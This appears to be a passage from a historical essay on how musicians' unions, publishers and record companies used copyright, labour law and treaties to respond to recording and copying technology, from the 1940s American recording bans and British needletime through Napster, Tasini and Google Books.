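The union did not direct the money to the musicians who had lost most. In the first round, most branches received $10.43 for each member in good standing, whether or not that member had lost work to recordings. The three largest branches received $2 for each member beyond the first 5,000. Time's *The Pied Piper of Chi* reported that most of the money went outside New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Some members complained that branches hired favourites instead of the unemployed.

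### The Lea Act and Taft–Hartley

Petrillo had given Congress an easy reason to act against him. In July 1942 he had made NBC cancel a series of concerts by the student orchestra of a summer music camp at Interlochen, Michigan, because the students were not union members. The union also made stations that broadcast amateurs pay for "standby" musicians, who did not play.

The Lea Act of April 1946 made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed, to pay for work that nobody did, or to pay for using records. A union could still ask for these things, but anyone who threatened a strike to get them risked a year in prison. Petrillo tested the law at once by calling a strike at a Chicago station that had refused to go from three musicians to six. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to three in June 1947. The trial judge later acquitted Petrillo for lack of proof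 that he had tried to force the station to hire unnecessary staff.

The union stopped collecting standby fees, and the number of musicians on station payrolls fell in the following years. The American Federation of Musicians' *Eventful Decade*, a booklet of cartoons about Petrillo, blames the Act for lost radio work. That is plausible, but the number of staff musicians was already falling before the Act passed. In 1949 stations paid about $10.75 million to 2,450 steady staff musicians, around seven times what the record fund was spending each year.

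The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, a general law on labour relations, threatened the AFM's fund. The United Mine Workers had won a welfare fund from coal companies, and critics feared that such payments would spread to other industries. Under section 302, employers could pay into a welfare fund only if it had a written purpose and they shared control equally with the union. The money could benefit only the contributing companies' employees and their families. The AFM ran its fund alone and spent the money on musicians, most of whom had never worked for a record company.

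### The second ban and the independent trust

The recording contracts expired at the end of 1947, and Petrillo called a second ban starting on 1 January 1948. He said his members would never record for the companies again, but few people believed him. The large companies had stockpiled so much music that they would have lost money if the ban had ended quickly, though smaller firms were less prepared. Foreign records and secret sessions by musicians using false names also weakened the ban, and by September Petrillo was ready to negotiate.

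Petrillo's union and the record companies signed an agreement on 14 December 1948. The companies would again pay a royalty, but an independent trustee would control the money instead of the union. The trustee would spend it on free public concerts and could hire musicians from outside the union. The companies chose the first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, whom the union also liked, and the Secretary of Labor would choose his successors. Because the trust served the public, the rule limiting benefits to the companies' own employees apparently did not apply. The Attorney General and the Labor Department's chief lawyer approved the arrangement because the trustee would not represent the union.

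The Music Performance Trust Fund's *75th Anniversary Supplement* lists 375 record manufacturers and 70 makers of recorded radio programmes among the signatories. The royalty ranged from 1 per cent of the retail price on records costing less than a dollar to 2.5 per cent on those costing more than two dollars. Unlike the composers' two-cent fee, it would rise with record prices.

By 1956 television film producers were also paying into the trust fund. According to Variety's *Music Trust Fund Allocations Soaring* (1956), the trustee was distributing $2.8 million in the year to June 1956 and planned almost $4 million for the next. The growing fund helped set off a revolt against Petrillo in the union's Los Angeles branch, whose members included many of the players who recorded for films. Their sessions generated royalties that paid for concerts by other musicians across the country. A House subcommittee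 held two days of hearings on the dispute in Los Angeles that May.

The trust still operates in the United States and Canada. The Music Performance Trust Fund reports that it helped pay for 2,777 performances and made more than 17,000 payments to musicians in the year to April 2015. Its *2023-24 Annual Report* (2025) lists 4,824 performances and just over $4.8 million in grants, or about $1,000 a performance. American consumer prices have risen more than elevenfold since 1956, so those grants were worth about a tenth of what the trustee had planned to spend in 1956–57.

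## Britain and the international treaty on performers' rights, 1933 to 1989

British musicians lost their cinema jobs to sound film at about the same time as American musicians. Membership of the Musicians' Union fell from about 20,000 in 1925 to fewer than 7,000 by 1934, according to *Cooperation and Conflict* (Williamson 2014), a study based on the union's archive. But British law had protected recordings since 1911, which gave British record companies a right that RCA lacked when it sued over Paul Whiteman's records. Although the union owned no part of this right, for about forty years it had a large say in how the companies used it.

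### A record in a Bristol restaurant

The Copyright Act of 1911 clearly barred people from copying records, but it was less clear whether record companies could also control who played them in public. At first the companies did not want that control. Williamson quotes the Gramophone Company telling a government committee in 1909 that public playing was a great advertisement, and that anyone who bought a record should be free to play it in public. The Depression changed the company's view. Turnover at the Gramophone Company and its rival Columbia fell by 90 per cent in the two years before they merged in 1931 to form EMI. Meanwhile, the society that collected performance fees for songwriters and music publishers was doing well, taking in £346,000 a year by 1935.

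In February 1933 Stephen Carwardine (also spelled Cawardine) played a record of an overture by Auber in his Bristol restaurant, and the Gramophone Company sued him. The judge ruled that August that the 1911 Act gave the company "the sole right to use that record for a performance in public". In May 1934 EMI and Decca, which dominated British recording, set up Phonographic Performance Limited (PPL) to sell licences to cafés, dance halls and broadcasters. PPL licensed records collectively on behalf of the record companies, not the performers.

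Composers and musicians complained that they were getting none of the money. PPL made a separate deal with the music publishers and offered performers 20 per cent of its net income. This payment was voluntary, since performers had no legal claim to it. At first PPL paid the musicians directly, without involving the union.

### How needletime worked

PPL's most important customer was the BBC, then the country's only broadcaster. Their first agreement, in 1935, allowed the BBC to play 14 hours of records a week on each station for £20,000. This weekly allowance became known as "needletime". Cloonan's *Negotiating needletime* (2016) describes the £20,000 as the fee for three years, but its table of agreements lists it as an annual fee, which fits better with the £30,000 a year that the BBC paid from 1938.

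At first the limit mainly suited the record companies, which feared that listeners would not buy a record they could hear on the radio. The union had taken little interest, because few of its members made records. By 1945 it saw records as a threat to live work, and at its conference that year it set out to limit the public use of records, to get paid for that use, and to gain some control over PPL's licences.

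The union could put pressure on both parties to the BBC's licence. Record companies needed its members to make records, and the companies had just seen American musicians refuse to record for more than two years. The BBC employed more musicians than anyone else in Britain, so a strike could have taken many of its programmes off the air.

In 1946 the union used this position to reach its own agreement with PPL, before PPL negotiated with the BBC. PPL promised to gradually reduce the hours of records the BBC could broadcast, and to put conditions into its licences for dance halls and other venues "to avoid the displacement of musicians". Some venues could play records only if they also employed live musicians. Under the licence PPL then negotiated with the BBC, the broadcaster's allowance fell from 30 hours a week in the first year to 22 in the third.

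The union later accepted more records on the air in return for jobs. In 1964 it agreed not to oppose another 47 hours of records a week, and the BBC promised to set up a training orchestra for about 65 young players. In 1978 and 1981 the BBC guaranteed to spend set amounts on live musicians. The BBC's head of copyright, R. G. Walford, wrote in 1971 that PPL imposed the limits on broadcasting records for legal reasons, but that they existed to protect the union's interests.

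| From | Hours of records a week on national radio | BBC's annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 14 per station | £20,000 |
| 1947 | 30, falling to 22 | £65,000 |
| 1958 | 22 | £100,000 |
| 1964 | 75 | £335,500 |
| 1968 | 82 | £400,062 |
| 1978 | 127 | £1.12 million |
| 1984 | 162 | £5 million |

These figures come from Cloonan. Most of the fees also covered television and regional programmes. Even the 162 hours allowed in 1984, which the BBC shared among four national networks, were too few for one station to play records nonstop for a week.

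Needletime depended on PPL's exclusive right, which let it refuse a licence or attach conditions to one. American song owners mostly lacked that power over piano rolls after 1909, so they could not have made a roll maker hire a pianist in return for a licence. PPL's power made British copyright unusually effective at limiting the use of recorded music, although the musicians who wanted those limits did not own the right.

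It is unclear whether British musicians would have stopped recording. Cloonan doubts that a strike like the American ones was ever likely, but PPL took the threat seriously. In 1970 it told a government minister that a strike would put £5 million of exports at risk. In 1980 the BBC planned to close five of its eleven orchestras, and its musicians went on strike. PPL warned the BBC that it could not fill the gaps with extra hours of records. The BBC eventually kept three of the five orchestras.

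### What the union did with its share

The 1946 agreement also changed how PPL paid performers. Artists named on a record continued to get 20 per cent of PPL's net income, through their record companies. For session players, whom companies hired by the job and often did not name, PPL paid the union 10 per cent for the first two years. After that, the union got 12.5 per cent and the companies kept the remaining 67.5 per cent.

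The union did not pass this money on to the session players. Its leaders thought the minority who made records were harming the majority who played live, so they decided to use the money "for the benefit of all musicians". Cloonan explains that paying the session players would also have been difficult, because few people had kept track of who played on which recording, and the players often did not know which company they were working for.

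The first payment, in 1951, was about £15,000, and by 1987 the union was receiving £1.3 million a year. According to Williamson, early beneficiaries included May Day dances, the Royal Philharmonic Orchestra and a fund for musicians' families in hardship. From 1959 the union put much of the money into creating live work, and in 1964 it advertised for an official to run a campaign called "Keep Music Live". It also lent money to the London Symphony Orchestra and to Ronnie Scott's jazz club in London when they were in financial trouble.

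PPL barred the union from using this money to support a strike or in any way that harmed the record companies, and let it spend only 5 per cent, later 10 per cent, on its own administration. Even so, the British union had more control over its fund than its American counterpart, which had to hand its fund to an independent trustee in 1948. In 1953 a member of the House of Lords called the British arrangement "a legalized racket".

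### Restrictive practice or job protection

Most historians of British radio have disliked needletime. Asa Briggs, who wrote the standard history of British broadcasting, blamed it on rich record manufacturers and protectionist trade unionists. Richard Witts, in a study of needletime, wrote of "Luddite gripes" from Hardie Ratcliffe, who led the union from 1948 to 1971.

When the BBC opened its pop station, Radio 1, in 1967, PPL did not allow it enough hours of records to fill the day. Presenters talked to pass the time, and the BBC's own dance orchestras played versions of the current hits, which gave listeners reason to be annoyed. By then the record companies were employing people to persuade the BBC to play their records, even though PPL limited how often it could do so. In 1974 a BBC manager complained that the BBC was paying about £5 a time to play records that the companies would gladly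 have paid it to play.

Former union officials remember needletime as a success. John Morton, once the union's general secretary, told Cloonan there was "absolutely no doubt" that allowing more records destroyed employment. Cloonan notes that many people outside the union also believed that records on the radio put musicians out of work, despite a lack of research on the question. The BBC employed a great many musicians under needletime, but it might have employed many of them anyway, because until at least the mid-1960s its managers generally agreed that music on the radio should be live where possible.

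The jobs the union protected were mostly in classical music. Pop musicians had less to gain from the limits on playing records, since they wanted stations to play theirs. They still got some work from the system, because the BBC invited bands, including the Beatles and the many groups who played for the presenter John Peel, to record sessions in its studios. Cloonan suggests in *Getting the Needle* that these recordings might not exist if the BBC had been free to play as many records as it wanted.

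Cloonan found that union members had discussed opposing the synthesizer at one branch meeting, but that this never became official policy. Witts was therefore wrong to write that the union opposed the instrument in the early 1980s, a claim that would suggest it resisted new instruments as well as records.

### How the limits ended

The first serious challenge came from pirate radio. In March 1964 Radio Caroline began broadcasting from a ship, and other stations soon followed. They played pop records without PPL licences, often around the clock. Some had tried to get licences, but PPL refused under pressure from the union. Manx Radio, a legal station on the Isle of Man, took PPL to the Performing Right Tribunal, which settled disputes over copyright licences. In 1965 the station won permission to use records for half its airtime.

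In 1967 Parliament made it illegal to supply the pirate radio ships, and the BBC launched Radio 1 to replace them. PPL and the union allowed only seven extra hours of recorded music a week for Radio 1 and its sister station, Radio 2. Several of the new presenters had come from the pirates and complained publicly about the limits. The union asked the BBC to discipline them, but many were freelancers who felt little need to follow BBC policy.

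Commercial radio stations opened in 1973 and got better terms. They could play records for half their airtime, up to nine hours a day. In the first year they paid PPL 3 per cent of their net advertising revenue, a share that would rise by one percentage point in each of the next four years. They also had to spend at least 3 per cent on live music. The stations disliked the price and the conditions, and in 1980 their trade association challenged PPL's charges before the tribunal. It lost at first, but kept lobbying Margaret Thatcher's government, which had taken office in 1979 and wanted freer markets and weaker unions.

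In 1988 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the government's competition body, investigated PPL. It concluded that needletime was anti-competitive and should end, along with the clauses that made venues hire live musicians. It did not criticise how the union had spent its share of the money, but said PPL should pay performers individually. The government put the recommendations into effect in 1989.

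The record companies lost much less than the union did. PPL could still charge broadcasters, although it could no longer limit how many hours of records they played. The union lost its income from PPL, the jobs it had secured at venues and its control over needletime. It handled the session players' money from 1989 to 1994, but had to divide it among the people who had played on the records. Williamson describes several musicians claiming to have played the same parts on famous records of the 1960s and 1970s. The union paid out nearly £12 million between 1994 and 1996, partly by guesswork. Some members then asked what had happened to the earlier money, and a session trumpeter, Freddie Staff, took legal action to see the union's accounts. Williamson found no evidence of wrongdoing.

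### The plan for an employment treaty

The British union won its share of PPL's money by private agreement. In the 1930s, musicians' unions in several countries were hoping to get something similar from an international treaty made through the International Labour Organization (ILO). Governments, employers and unions all vote in the ILO, which had been studying performers' problems since 1926.

The musicians had gone to the ILO partly because authors and composers did not want to share copyright with them. In 1928 the French delegation helped defeat an Italian proposal to add performers to the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on authors' rights. Egloff (2017), in *Copyright Stories*, adds that performers disagreed about what to ask for. An individual right would mostly have benefited soloists and conductors, who could claim that their interpretations were personal. Unions of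 orchestral players preferred that users of recorded music make a single payment, which could fund free concerts and give unemployed musicians work.

The ILO therefore proposed collective rights based on employment law. In *Benito's IFPI Royalty System*, a short account of the dispute, the historian Fleischer says the aim was to give musicians' unions control over recorded music in places such as cafés and restaurants, where their members were losing work. Musicians would not have needed to make a record to benefit. Unlike copyright, the proposal dealt directly with the loss of work.

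In November 1933, three months after the Carwardine judgment, the record companies met in Rome at the invitation of Confindustria, the Fascist confederation of Italian industry, and founded the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI). Their main Italian supporter was Amedeo Giannini, a confidant of Mussolini. Giannini argued that a record company was a kind of author because it chose the music and the performers and decided where to put the microphones. He thought the musicians' own work did not deserve copyright.

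The next summer, at a meeting in Stresa, Italy, IFPI and representatives of a few composers' societies called for a treaty to protect record companies. Italy planned a diplomatic conference on it for December 1935, but invaded Ethiopia that October and could no longer host the conference. By 1939 there were two rival projects. The International Labour Office had prepared a report, *Rights of performers in broadcasting, television and the mechanical reproduction of sounds* (1939), for the ILO's 1940 conference. An Italian-led group of experts, meeting at Samaden in Switzerland, had drafted a treaty that covered both performers and record companies but favoured the companies. The war stopped work on both projects.

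### Why the ILO gave up in 1949

After the war a new international federation of musicians asked the ILO to resume its work, and the ILO called a meeting for October 1949. IFPI's director, Brian Bramall, opposed the plan and wanted to start again from the Samaden draft, working with the office that ran the Berne Convention. Egloff explains that the ILO could act only if unions, employers and governments agreed. The record companies counted as employers, so they could block the project. The meeting told ILO officials to stop work on their own treaty and cooperate with the Berne office.

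Three years earlier, record companies in Britain had accepted a deal with the union because they risked losing the musicians they needed for new records. But at the ILO the musicians needed the record companies' consent, and the companies risked very little by refusing.

Fleischer shows that other outcomes were possible. By 1949 the Scandinavian countries had drafted a law that would have entitled musicians to payment whenever their records were broadcast or played in public. It would have protected record companies only against copying. But in 1951 a committee of experts in Rome produced a draft much closer to what IFPI wanted. It covered what lawyers now call neighbouring rights, which are similar to copyright and apply to performers, record companies and broadcasters. The draft would have given exclusive rights to the companies and broadcasters but not to the performers.

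Fleischer argues in the abstract of his longer research article, reproduced in The 1709 Blog's *Neighbouring rights and Fascist Italy* (2015), that the eventual treaty owed something to the legal philosophy of Italian Fascism. He is a critic of copyright who helped found Sweden's Piracy Bureau. Egloff relies heavily on his research, so the two accounts are not independent. But the link to the pre-war work is real, since the official report of the 1961 conference, printed in the United International Bureaux for the Protection of Intellectual Property's *Rome Convention* (1961), lists the Samaden meeting among the preparations.

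Fascist Italy's influence better explains why performers shared a treaty with the record companies, instead of getting their own, than why the companies claimed payment. The companies had won the right to be paid in a British court before IFPI existed, and by 1949 IFPI had dropped Giannini's theory of the company as author and based its case on the money its members invested.

### What the Rome Convention gave each side

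After ten more years of drafts and meetings, delegates adopted the Rome Convention on 26 October 1961. It gave record companies "the right to authorise or prohibit" copying of their records, but gave performers only "the possibility of preventing" certain uses. Performers could object if someone broadcast or recorded a live performance without their consent, or copied a recording for a purpose they had not agreed to. Czechoslovakia proposed using the same wording for performers as for the companies, but the conference refused. The weaker phrase allowed countries such as Britain to keep protecting performers through criminal law, without giving them a right of their own.

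Once musicians had agreed to make a record, they could not use the Convention to keep it off the radio. Under Article 12, they might be paid when a station played it. The conference report calls this article the most difficult problem the delegates faced. It requires a broadcaster or other user to make one fair payment "to the performers, or to the producers of the phonograms, or to both". Each country could choose who would be paid. Argentina proposed that performers get a share everywhere, but withdrew the proposal after several delegations said it would keep their countries from joining. Cuba then reintroduced it without success.

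Article 12 passed by 20 votes to 8, with 9 countries abstaining, including the United States. Countries could opt out of it completely, so a country could join the Convention and require no payment when radio stations played records. Broadcasters, meanwhile, gained the right to stop others recording or rebroadcasting their programmes.

The Convention did not limit the hours of recorded music or set aside money for live concerts. A café violinist who had lost her job to a gramophone and had never made a record could claim nothing under it, though the ILO had set out to help musicians like her.

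The amount recording musicians received depended on national law and bargaining. In Sweden, according to Fleischer, radio stations paid IFPI a yearly sum, and IFPI gave the musicians' unions half of what remained after its expenses. British performers continued to rely on PPL's voluntary payments, and gained a legal right to a share only in 1996, when Britain applied a European directive. Aguilar (2019), in *The collective management of performers’ rights in the UK*, points out that even then the law made the record company, not the broadcaster, responsible for paying them. The companies agreed to give performers half of what they collected.

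## Photocopiers, tapes and digital libraries, 1960s to 2015

Musicians' unions in Britain and the United States had argued that recordings took away their members' jobs. From the 1960s, American disputes over new copying machines were more often about lost sales, and later about unpaid licence fees. The plaintiffs were usually publishers, film studios and record companies, and they objected mostly to copying by their own customers.

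### Photocopying at the medical libraries

In 1968 Williams & Wilkins, a Baltimore publisher of 37 medical journals, sued the US government over photocopying at two federal libraries. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could ask their library for a copy of almost any article and keep it. In 1970 the NIH library spent about $85,000 on journals and $86,000 on photocopying, which produced about 930,000 pages. The National Library of Medicine sent out 120,000 photocopied articles a year for free, mostly to other libraries. The publisher was willing to let the copying continue if the libraries paid a royalty.

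In *Williams & Wilkins Company v. The United States* (1973), the US Court of Claims ruled for the government by four votes to three. Judge Davis found that the copying was fair use, mainly because the publisher could not show that it had lost any money. Subscriptions to the four journals in the case had risen between 1958 and 1969. The company's chairman admitted that he was relying on "general business common sense" and on what he heard from subscribers and librarians. Davis thought that researchers who could not get a photocopy would take notes, wait for the library's copy or do without, and that few would buy a subscription. He had no doubt that medical research would suffer if the copying stopped.

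Subscriptions might have risen faster without photocopying, so their growth does not prove that photocopying was harmless. But the publisher had to prove its loss, and it had never studied whether photocopying caused one.

Nobody in the case had lost a job to a photocopier. Journals rarely paid the scientists who wrote the articles, and some of those scientists testified in favour of the copying. A royalty would have gone to the publisher and the medical societies that shared its profits. The machines probably displaced typists, if they displaced anyone. A book publishers' representative had told Congress in 1965 that most library photocopying replaced note-taking, typing and borrowing rather than purchases.

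Davis quoted the piano-roll decision of 1908 and, like the judges in that case, left the problem to Congress. He could allow the copying or forbid it, but he could not set a royalty. In *Williams & Wilkins Co. v. United States* (1975), the US Supreme Court split evenly, with one justice not taking part. The split left the government's victory in place without an opinion to guide other courts.

### The Copyright Clearance Center and Texaco

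The Copyright Act of 1976 put fair use into the statute but did not settle when photocopying was fair. Congress had suggested that publishers set up a body to sell permission to copy, and the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) opened in 1978, according to Publishers Weekly's *CCC Gearing Up for Rights Compliance in the Digital Age* (1999).

Patry (1995), in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, explains that the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) sold two kinds of licence. A company could report each copy and pay a fee set by the publisher, or it could pay CCC a fixed sum each year and report nothing. By the end of 1989 the two licences together had brought in only about $27 million. Publishers wanted large companies to buy the annual licence, because a company that paid by the copy could report too few copies and claim fair use if caught.

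In 1985 six publishers sued the oil company Texaco. Texaco was paying for each photocopy it reported, but it reported very few for a company with several hundred researchers. To avoid searching everyone's files, the two sides agreed to examine the copying of one scientist chosen at random. The scientist, a chemical engineer named Donald Chickering, had copies of eight complete articles from a journal called *Catalysis*. Texaco's laboratory subscribed to one copy of the journal until 1983, and later to two and then three.

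In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc* (1992), Texaco argued that industrial scientists had always copied articles this way. Judge Pierre Leval of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the defence, and a federal appeals court agreed with him two to one in 1994. Chickering had mostly wanted the articles on his shelf in case he needed them, so the copies served the same purpose as the journal. The copies also helped Texaco develop products to sell, whereas the NIH researchers had worked for the government.

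### The circular argument about licence fees

The Texaco judges still had to decide what the publishers had lost. Hardly anyone bought single journal articles from a publisher, so the main loss was the licence fees Texaco had not paid, but it owed those fees only if it needed a licence.

Suppose a company copies 1,000 articles, and a licence would have cost $5 for each. The publishers lost $5,000 only if the copying was not fair use, because fair use requires no payment. A court that counts the $5,000 as evidence against fair use has therefore assumed its conclusion. The Court of Claims refused to count lost royalties for this reason in 1973, and Judge Jacobs repeated the objection in his dissent in the Texaco case.

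Judge Newman, writing for the majority, answered that copying without payment is "less fair" when there is an easy way to pay. He thought the reasoning would be circular only if the existence of a licence decided the case by itself. He counted lost fees only from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop.

This answer gives rights holders a way to strengthen their case. In 1973 the judges had doubted that Williams & Wilkins had a workable licensing system. Publishers then helped build one, and in 1994 the court counted the fees it would have collected as their loss. Patry, who had represented the publishers early in the case, welcomed the result but did not want the argument to become a general rule. He pointed out that an owner may prefer to negotiate with each user, and that this should not make unlicensed copying any fairer.

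People who buy licences out of caution can strengthen copyright owners' case, because each licence is evidence of a market. When the Copyright Clearance Center tried to sell licences to federal agencies in the late 1990s, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1999) advised the agencies to exclude from the licences any copying they believed in good faith was not infringing.

Texaco settled in May 1995, paying a seven-figure sum and agreeing to take annual licences for the next five years. CCC's payments to rights holders reached $41.6 million in the year to June 1998 and $188.7 million in fiscal 2013, according to Publishers Weekly's *CCC Paid a Record $188.7 Million in Royalties in 2013*. Companies kept their photocopiers and paid for some of what they copied. This was practical because a few hundred large organisations did much of the copying, and they could buy permission from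 one office. Journal authors had usually assigned their copyrights to the publishers, so any share they received depended on their contracts.

### Video recorders in the home

Households were much harder to charge for copying. In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, a video recorder that could tape television programmes. They wanted damages, Sony's profits and a court order to stop it making and selling the machine.

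Two Hollywood unions, the stagehands' union and the Writers Guild of America West, filed briefs supporting the studios, but the industry's public case was mainly about revenue. Jack Valenti, the studios' chief lobbyist, told Congress that the recorder was an assault on their "fiscal security" and compared it to "a great tidal wave just off the shore". *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives to Support Creative Workers* (Slater, 2025) quotes the speech as an example of a false alarm. Slater used to work on public policy at Google, which has often relied on fair use.

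In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a company may sell copying equipment capable of substantial uses that do not infringe copyright. Most owners used Sony's Betamax for "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch once later and then erase. The Court decided that time-shifting free broadcasts at home was fair use. In the studios' own survey, about 75 per cent of owners used their machines this way at least half the time. In Sony's survey, about 82 per cent watched at least as much ordinary television as before. The studios had no evidence that owners watched less.

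The studios therefore got neither a ban nor a payment from Sony. But they still had the exclusive right to sell copies of their films, and people with video recorders wanted tapes to play. By the late 1980s, American home video earned more than cinema tickets. If the studios had won their injunction, they might have blocked the machine that created this market.

### The 1992 levy on digital recorders

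Music copied from one ordinary cassette to another sounded worse with each generation of copies, but a digital copy of a digital copy could sound as good as the original. In the late 1980s the threat of lawsuits kept digital audio tape recorders mostly out of American shops. When Sony began selling them in 1990, songwriters and music publishers sued.

The two industries then negotiated a compromise, which Congress passed as the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. The U.S. Copyright Office described the problem as copyright owners' lost sales and royalties. The Act let people record music at home for their own use and required digital recorders to block copies of copies. It also set a levy of 2 per cent of the wholesale price of each recorder, up to $8 for most machines, and 3 per cent on blank digital tapes and discs. The Act's text, reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Royalties Established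 Under "Audio Home Recording Act" of 1992*, barred anyone from importing or making these products for sale without paying the levy.

The Act fixed how the money would be divided:

| Recipient | Share of each $100 |
|---|---|
| Record companies | $38.40 |
| Featured performers | $25.60 |
| Music publishers | $16.67 |
| Songwriters | $16.67 |
| Session musicians | $1.75 |
| Session singers | $0.92 |

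Session players had a legal share, which the 1909 Act had not given them, but it was less than 2 per cent. Only those who had played on a recording qualified, whereas the trust fund of 1948 hired musicians whether or not they had recorded.

In the end there was little money to divide, because American consumers never took to digital audio tape or to the MiniDisc, a small recordable disc that Sony launched in 1992. High prices, the years of delay and a shortage of albums on digital tape probably mattered more than the charge, which was only $8 on a machine costing several hundred dollars.

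Congress had tied the 1992 levy to a narrow class of machines, and few people bought them. People began copying music with computers, which the levy did not cover. In 1999 a federal appeals court decided that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was exempt too, because it copied its files from a computer's hard drive. The compulsory licence of 1909 had lasted longer because it applied to any mechanical reproduction of a song, so it covered records as well as piano rolls.

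### How record companies closed Napster

Napster, which opened in June 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers. The files stayed on the users' machines, but the company's servers kept an index of who had which song. The major record companies sued Napster in December 1999. By early 2001, tens of millions of people were using it.

In *A&M Records v. Napster*, a federal appeals court ruled against Napster in February 2001. Napster's users were getting free copies of music they would otherwise have had to buy, and the record companies had evidence of falling sales near college campuses. The court also counted harm to the companies' plans to sell downloads, although they had barely begun selling them. Napster relied on the Sony decision, but Sony had no control over a Betamax once a shop had sold it. Napster ran its index every day, knew that particular files infringed,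 and could remove them or block the people sharing them.

Later that month Napster offered the record companies $1 billion over five years, and they refused. It had also asked the court to order a royalty instead of an injunction, but the judges declined to impose what would have been a compulsory licence. The trial court then ordered Napster to block the songs the companies listed, but Napster's filters let some through. Napster stopped all file sharing in July 2001, never resumed it, and went bankrupt the next year.

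Napster is the clearest example in this period of copyright closing a service. It depended on a central index run by one company, so a single court order was enough to shut it down. Users moved to programs such as Kazaa, which had no such index. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that companies could be liable for encouraging people to infringe, but this did not end file sharing either. American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014, though economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to file sharing.

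Napster was replaced by licensed services, first Apple's iTunes store, which opened in 2003 and sold songs for 99 cents each, and later subscription services such as Spotify. People still got their music online, but from companies that had accepted the record labels' terms. The lawsuit did not protect jobs in record shops, which lost customers to the legal services as well.

### Freelance writers win and then lose

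In a case about newspaper databases, the workers themselves owned the copyrights. Jonathan Tasini, the president of the National Writers Union, and five other freelancers wrote 21 articles for the *New York Times*, *Newsday* and *Sports Illustrated* between 1990 and 1993. The publishers supplied the full text of their issues to Nexis, a database that charged for searches. The *Times* also licensed its articles for two sets of CD-ROMs. None of the writers had agreed to this or received any extra money.

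The US Supreme Court, in *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001), ruled for the writers by seven votes to two. Unless a contract provides otherwise, a publisher may publish a freelancer's article only in the original issue, a revision of it or a later issue of the same publication. Justice Ginsburg held that the databases were none of these because users saw each article separately, whereas microfilm kept each page in its place. According to Computerworld New Zealand's *US Supreme Court says newspapers violated copyright online*, Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the files for one day's paper could count as a revision, just as a Braille edition would.

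The publishers had warned that losing would leave gaps in the historical record. Ginsburg replied that a court need not order the publishers to remove anything, and that they could negotiate payment with the writers. She noted that a journalists' union and a newspaper in France had reached such an agreement after a similar ruling.

The *Times* instead began deleting articles. About 115,000 pieces that 27,000 freelancers had published between 1980 and 1995 were at risk. Writers who wanted to keep their work in the archive could sign a release giving up any claim to payment.

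The ruling changed little for new work. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Freelance writers win case over electronic reprint rights* (2001) said publishers would have to pay freelancers or negotiate other terms. Ginsburg had pointed out that publishers could protect themselves by contract, and many already did. The *Times* had started demanding all rights from its freelancers in 1995, while the case was still in the lower courts. A writer who refused could lose the assignment, and antitrust law made it risky for freelancers to refuse together.

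A separate class action over the old articles paid about 2,500 writers a little over $9 million in 2018, or about $3,700 each. The databases stayed in business throughout. Owning the right let the freelancers collect for past copying, but it didn't give them enough bargaining power to keep that right in their next contract.

### Google Books

In 2004 Google began scanning the collections of large libraries, and eventually copied more than 20 million books. Many were still in copyright, and Google did not ask the rights holders for permission. The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, sued in 2005.

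The case nearly ended in a licence. Under a settlement proposed in 2008, Google would have paid $125 million, including at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, and shared the income from selling access to whole books with copyright owners. A judge rejected the deal in 2011, largely because it would have let Google sell books whose copyright owners had never agreed.

In October 2015 a federal appeals court decided that Google's scanning was fair use. Judge Leval, who had ruled against Texaco 23 years earlier, wrote the opinion. Texaco and Google had both copied complete works to help a profitable business, but Chickering received whole articles he could read in place of the journal. A Google Books search showed at most three "snippets", each about an eighth of a page. Google also kept parts of every book out of view, so nobody could piece together a whole one. After weeks of trying,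 the plaintiffs' researchers had recovered no more than 16 per cent of a book, in scattered fragments.

Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales. A student who needed only a date might find it in a snippet and not buy the book, but copyright does not cover facts such as dates. The authors also claimed lost fees for licensing search and snippets. Leval answered that copyright gave them no right to charge for information about their books, so they had no such fees to lose. He avoided the circular argument by deciding what the authors' rights covered before counting lost fees.

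Authors received nothing from the ruling, and Google kept its search engine. Google still needed permission to show readers whole copyrighted books. Without the settlement, readers could search millions of scanned, out-of-print books that were still in copyright, but they mostly could not read them.

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), a law professor's submission in the lawsuits against OpenAI, draws a general rule from this and similar cases. Under this rule, technical copying is fair if it does not convey the author's expression to a new audience and does no significant harm to the market. Two federal judges relied on these cases in 2025 when they found that training AI models on books could be fair use.

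## Why copyright became the usual route

In most of these disputes, copyright owners, rather than the people who had lost work, went to court or to Congress over copying. Publishers sued over piano rolls and photocopies, and record companies sued over Napster. Displaced musicians relied mainly on their unions. An explanation therefore has to cover both why owners so often had a usable claim and why workers rarely had a better one.

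Five explanations are plausible. The law may have ruled out other ways to fight. The machines may have depended on the work of the people they displaced. Rights holders may have been few, rich and well organised. Copyright claims may be easy to settle with a payment. Legislators may respond better to a complaint of theft than to a plea to protect a job.

### Whether workers had other routes

Workers could not sue over fair competition, and antitrust law kept most freelancers from bargaining together. Congress restricted the musicians' union in 1946 and 1947, and record companies blocked the plan for a labour treaty in 1949. This lack of other options best explains the use of copyright by freelance writers. They could not safely boycott the *New York Times*, so a copyright suit was almost the only way to put pressure on it.

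This explanation fits the musicians less well. Fred Waring sued a radio station about a decade before Congress acted against the union, and the union was still free to strike in 1942. Performers also could not use federal copyright, because it gave them no rights over their recordings.

Newspaper printers were better able to resist. Advertisers often sent newspapers a ready-made mould, from which the paper could cast a printing plate without setting any type. Under union rules, printers later set the same advertisement anyway, checked it and melted down the type, a practice they called "setting bogus". The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 barred unions from making employers pay for work that nobody did, and that November the newspaper publishers' association filed charges against the International Typographical Union.

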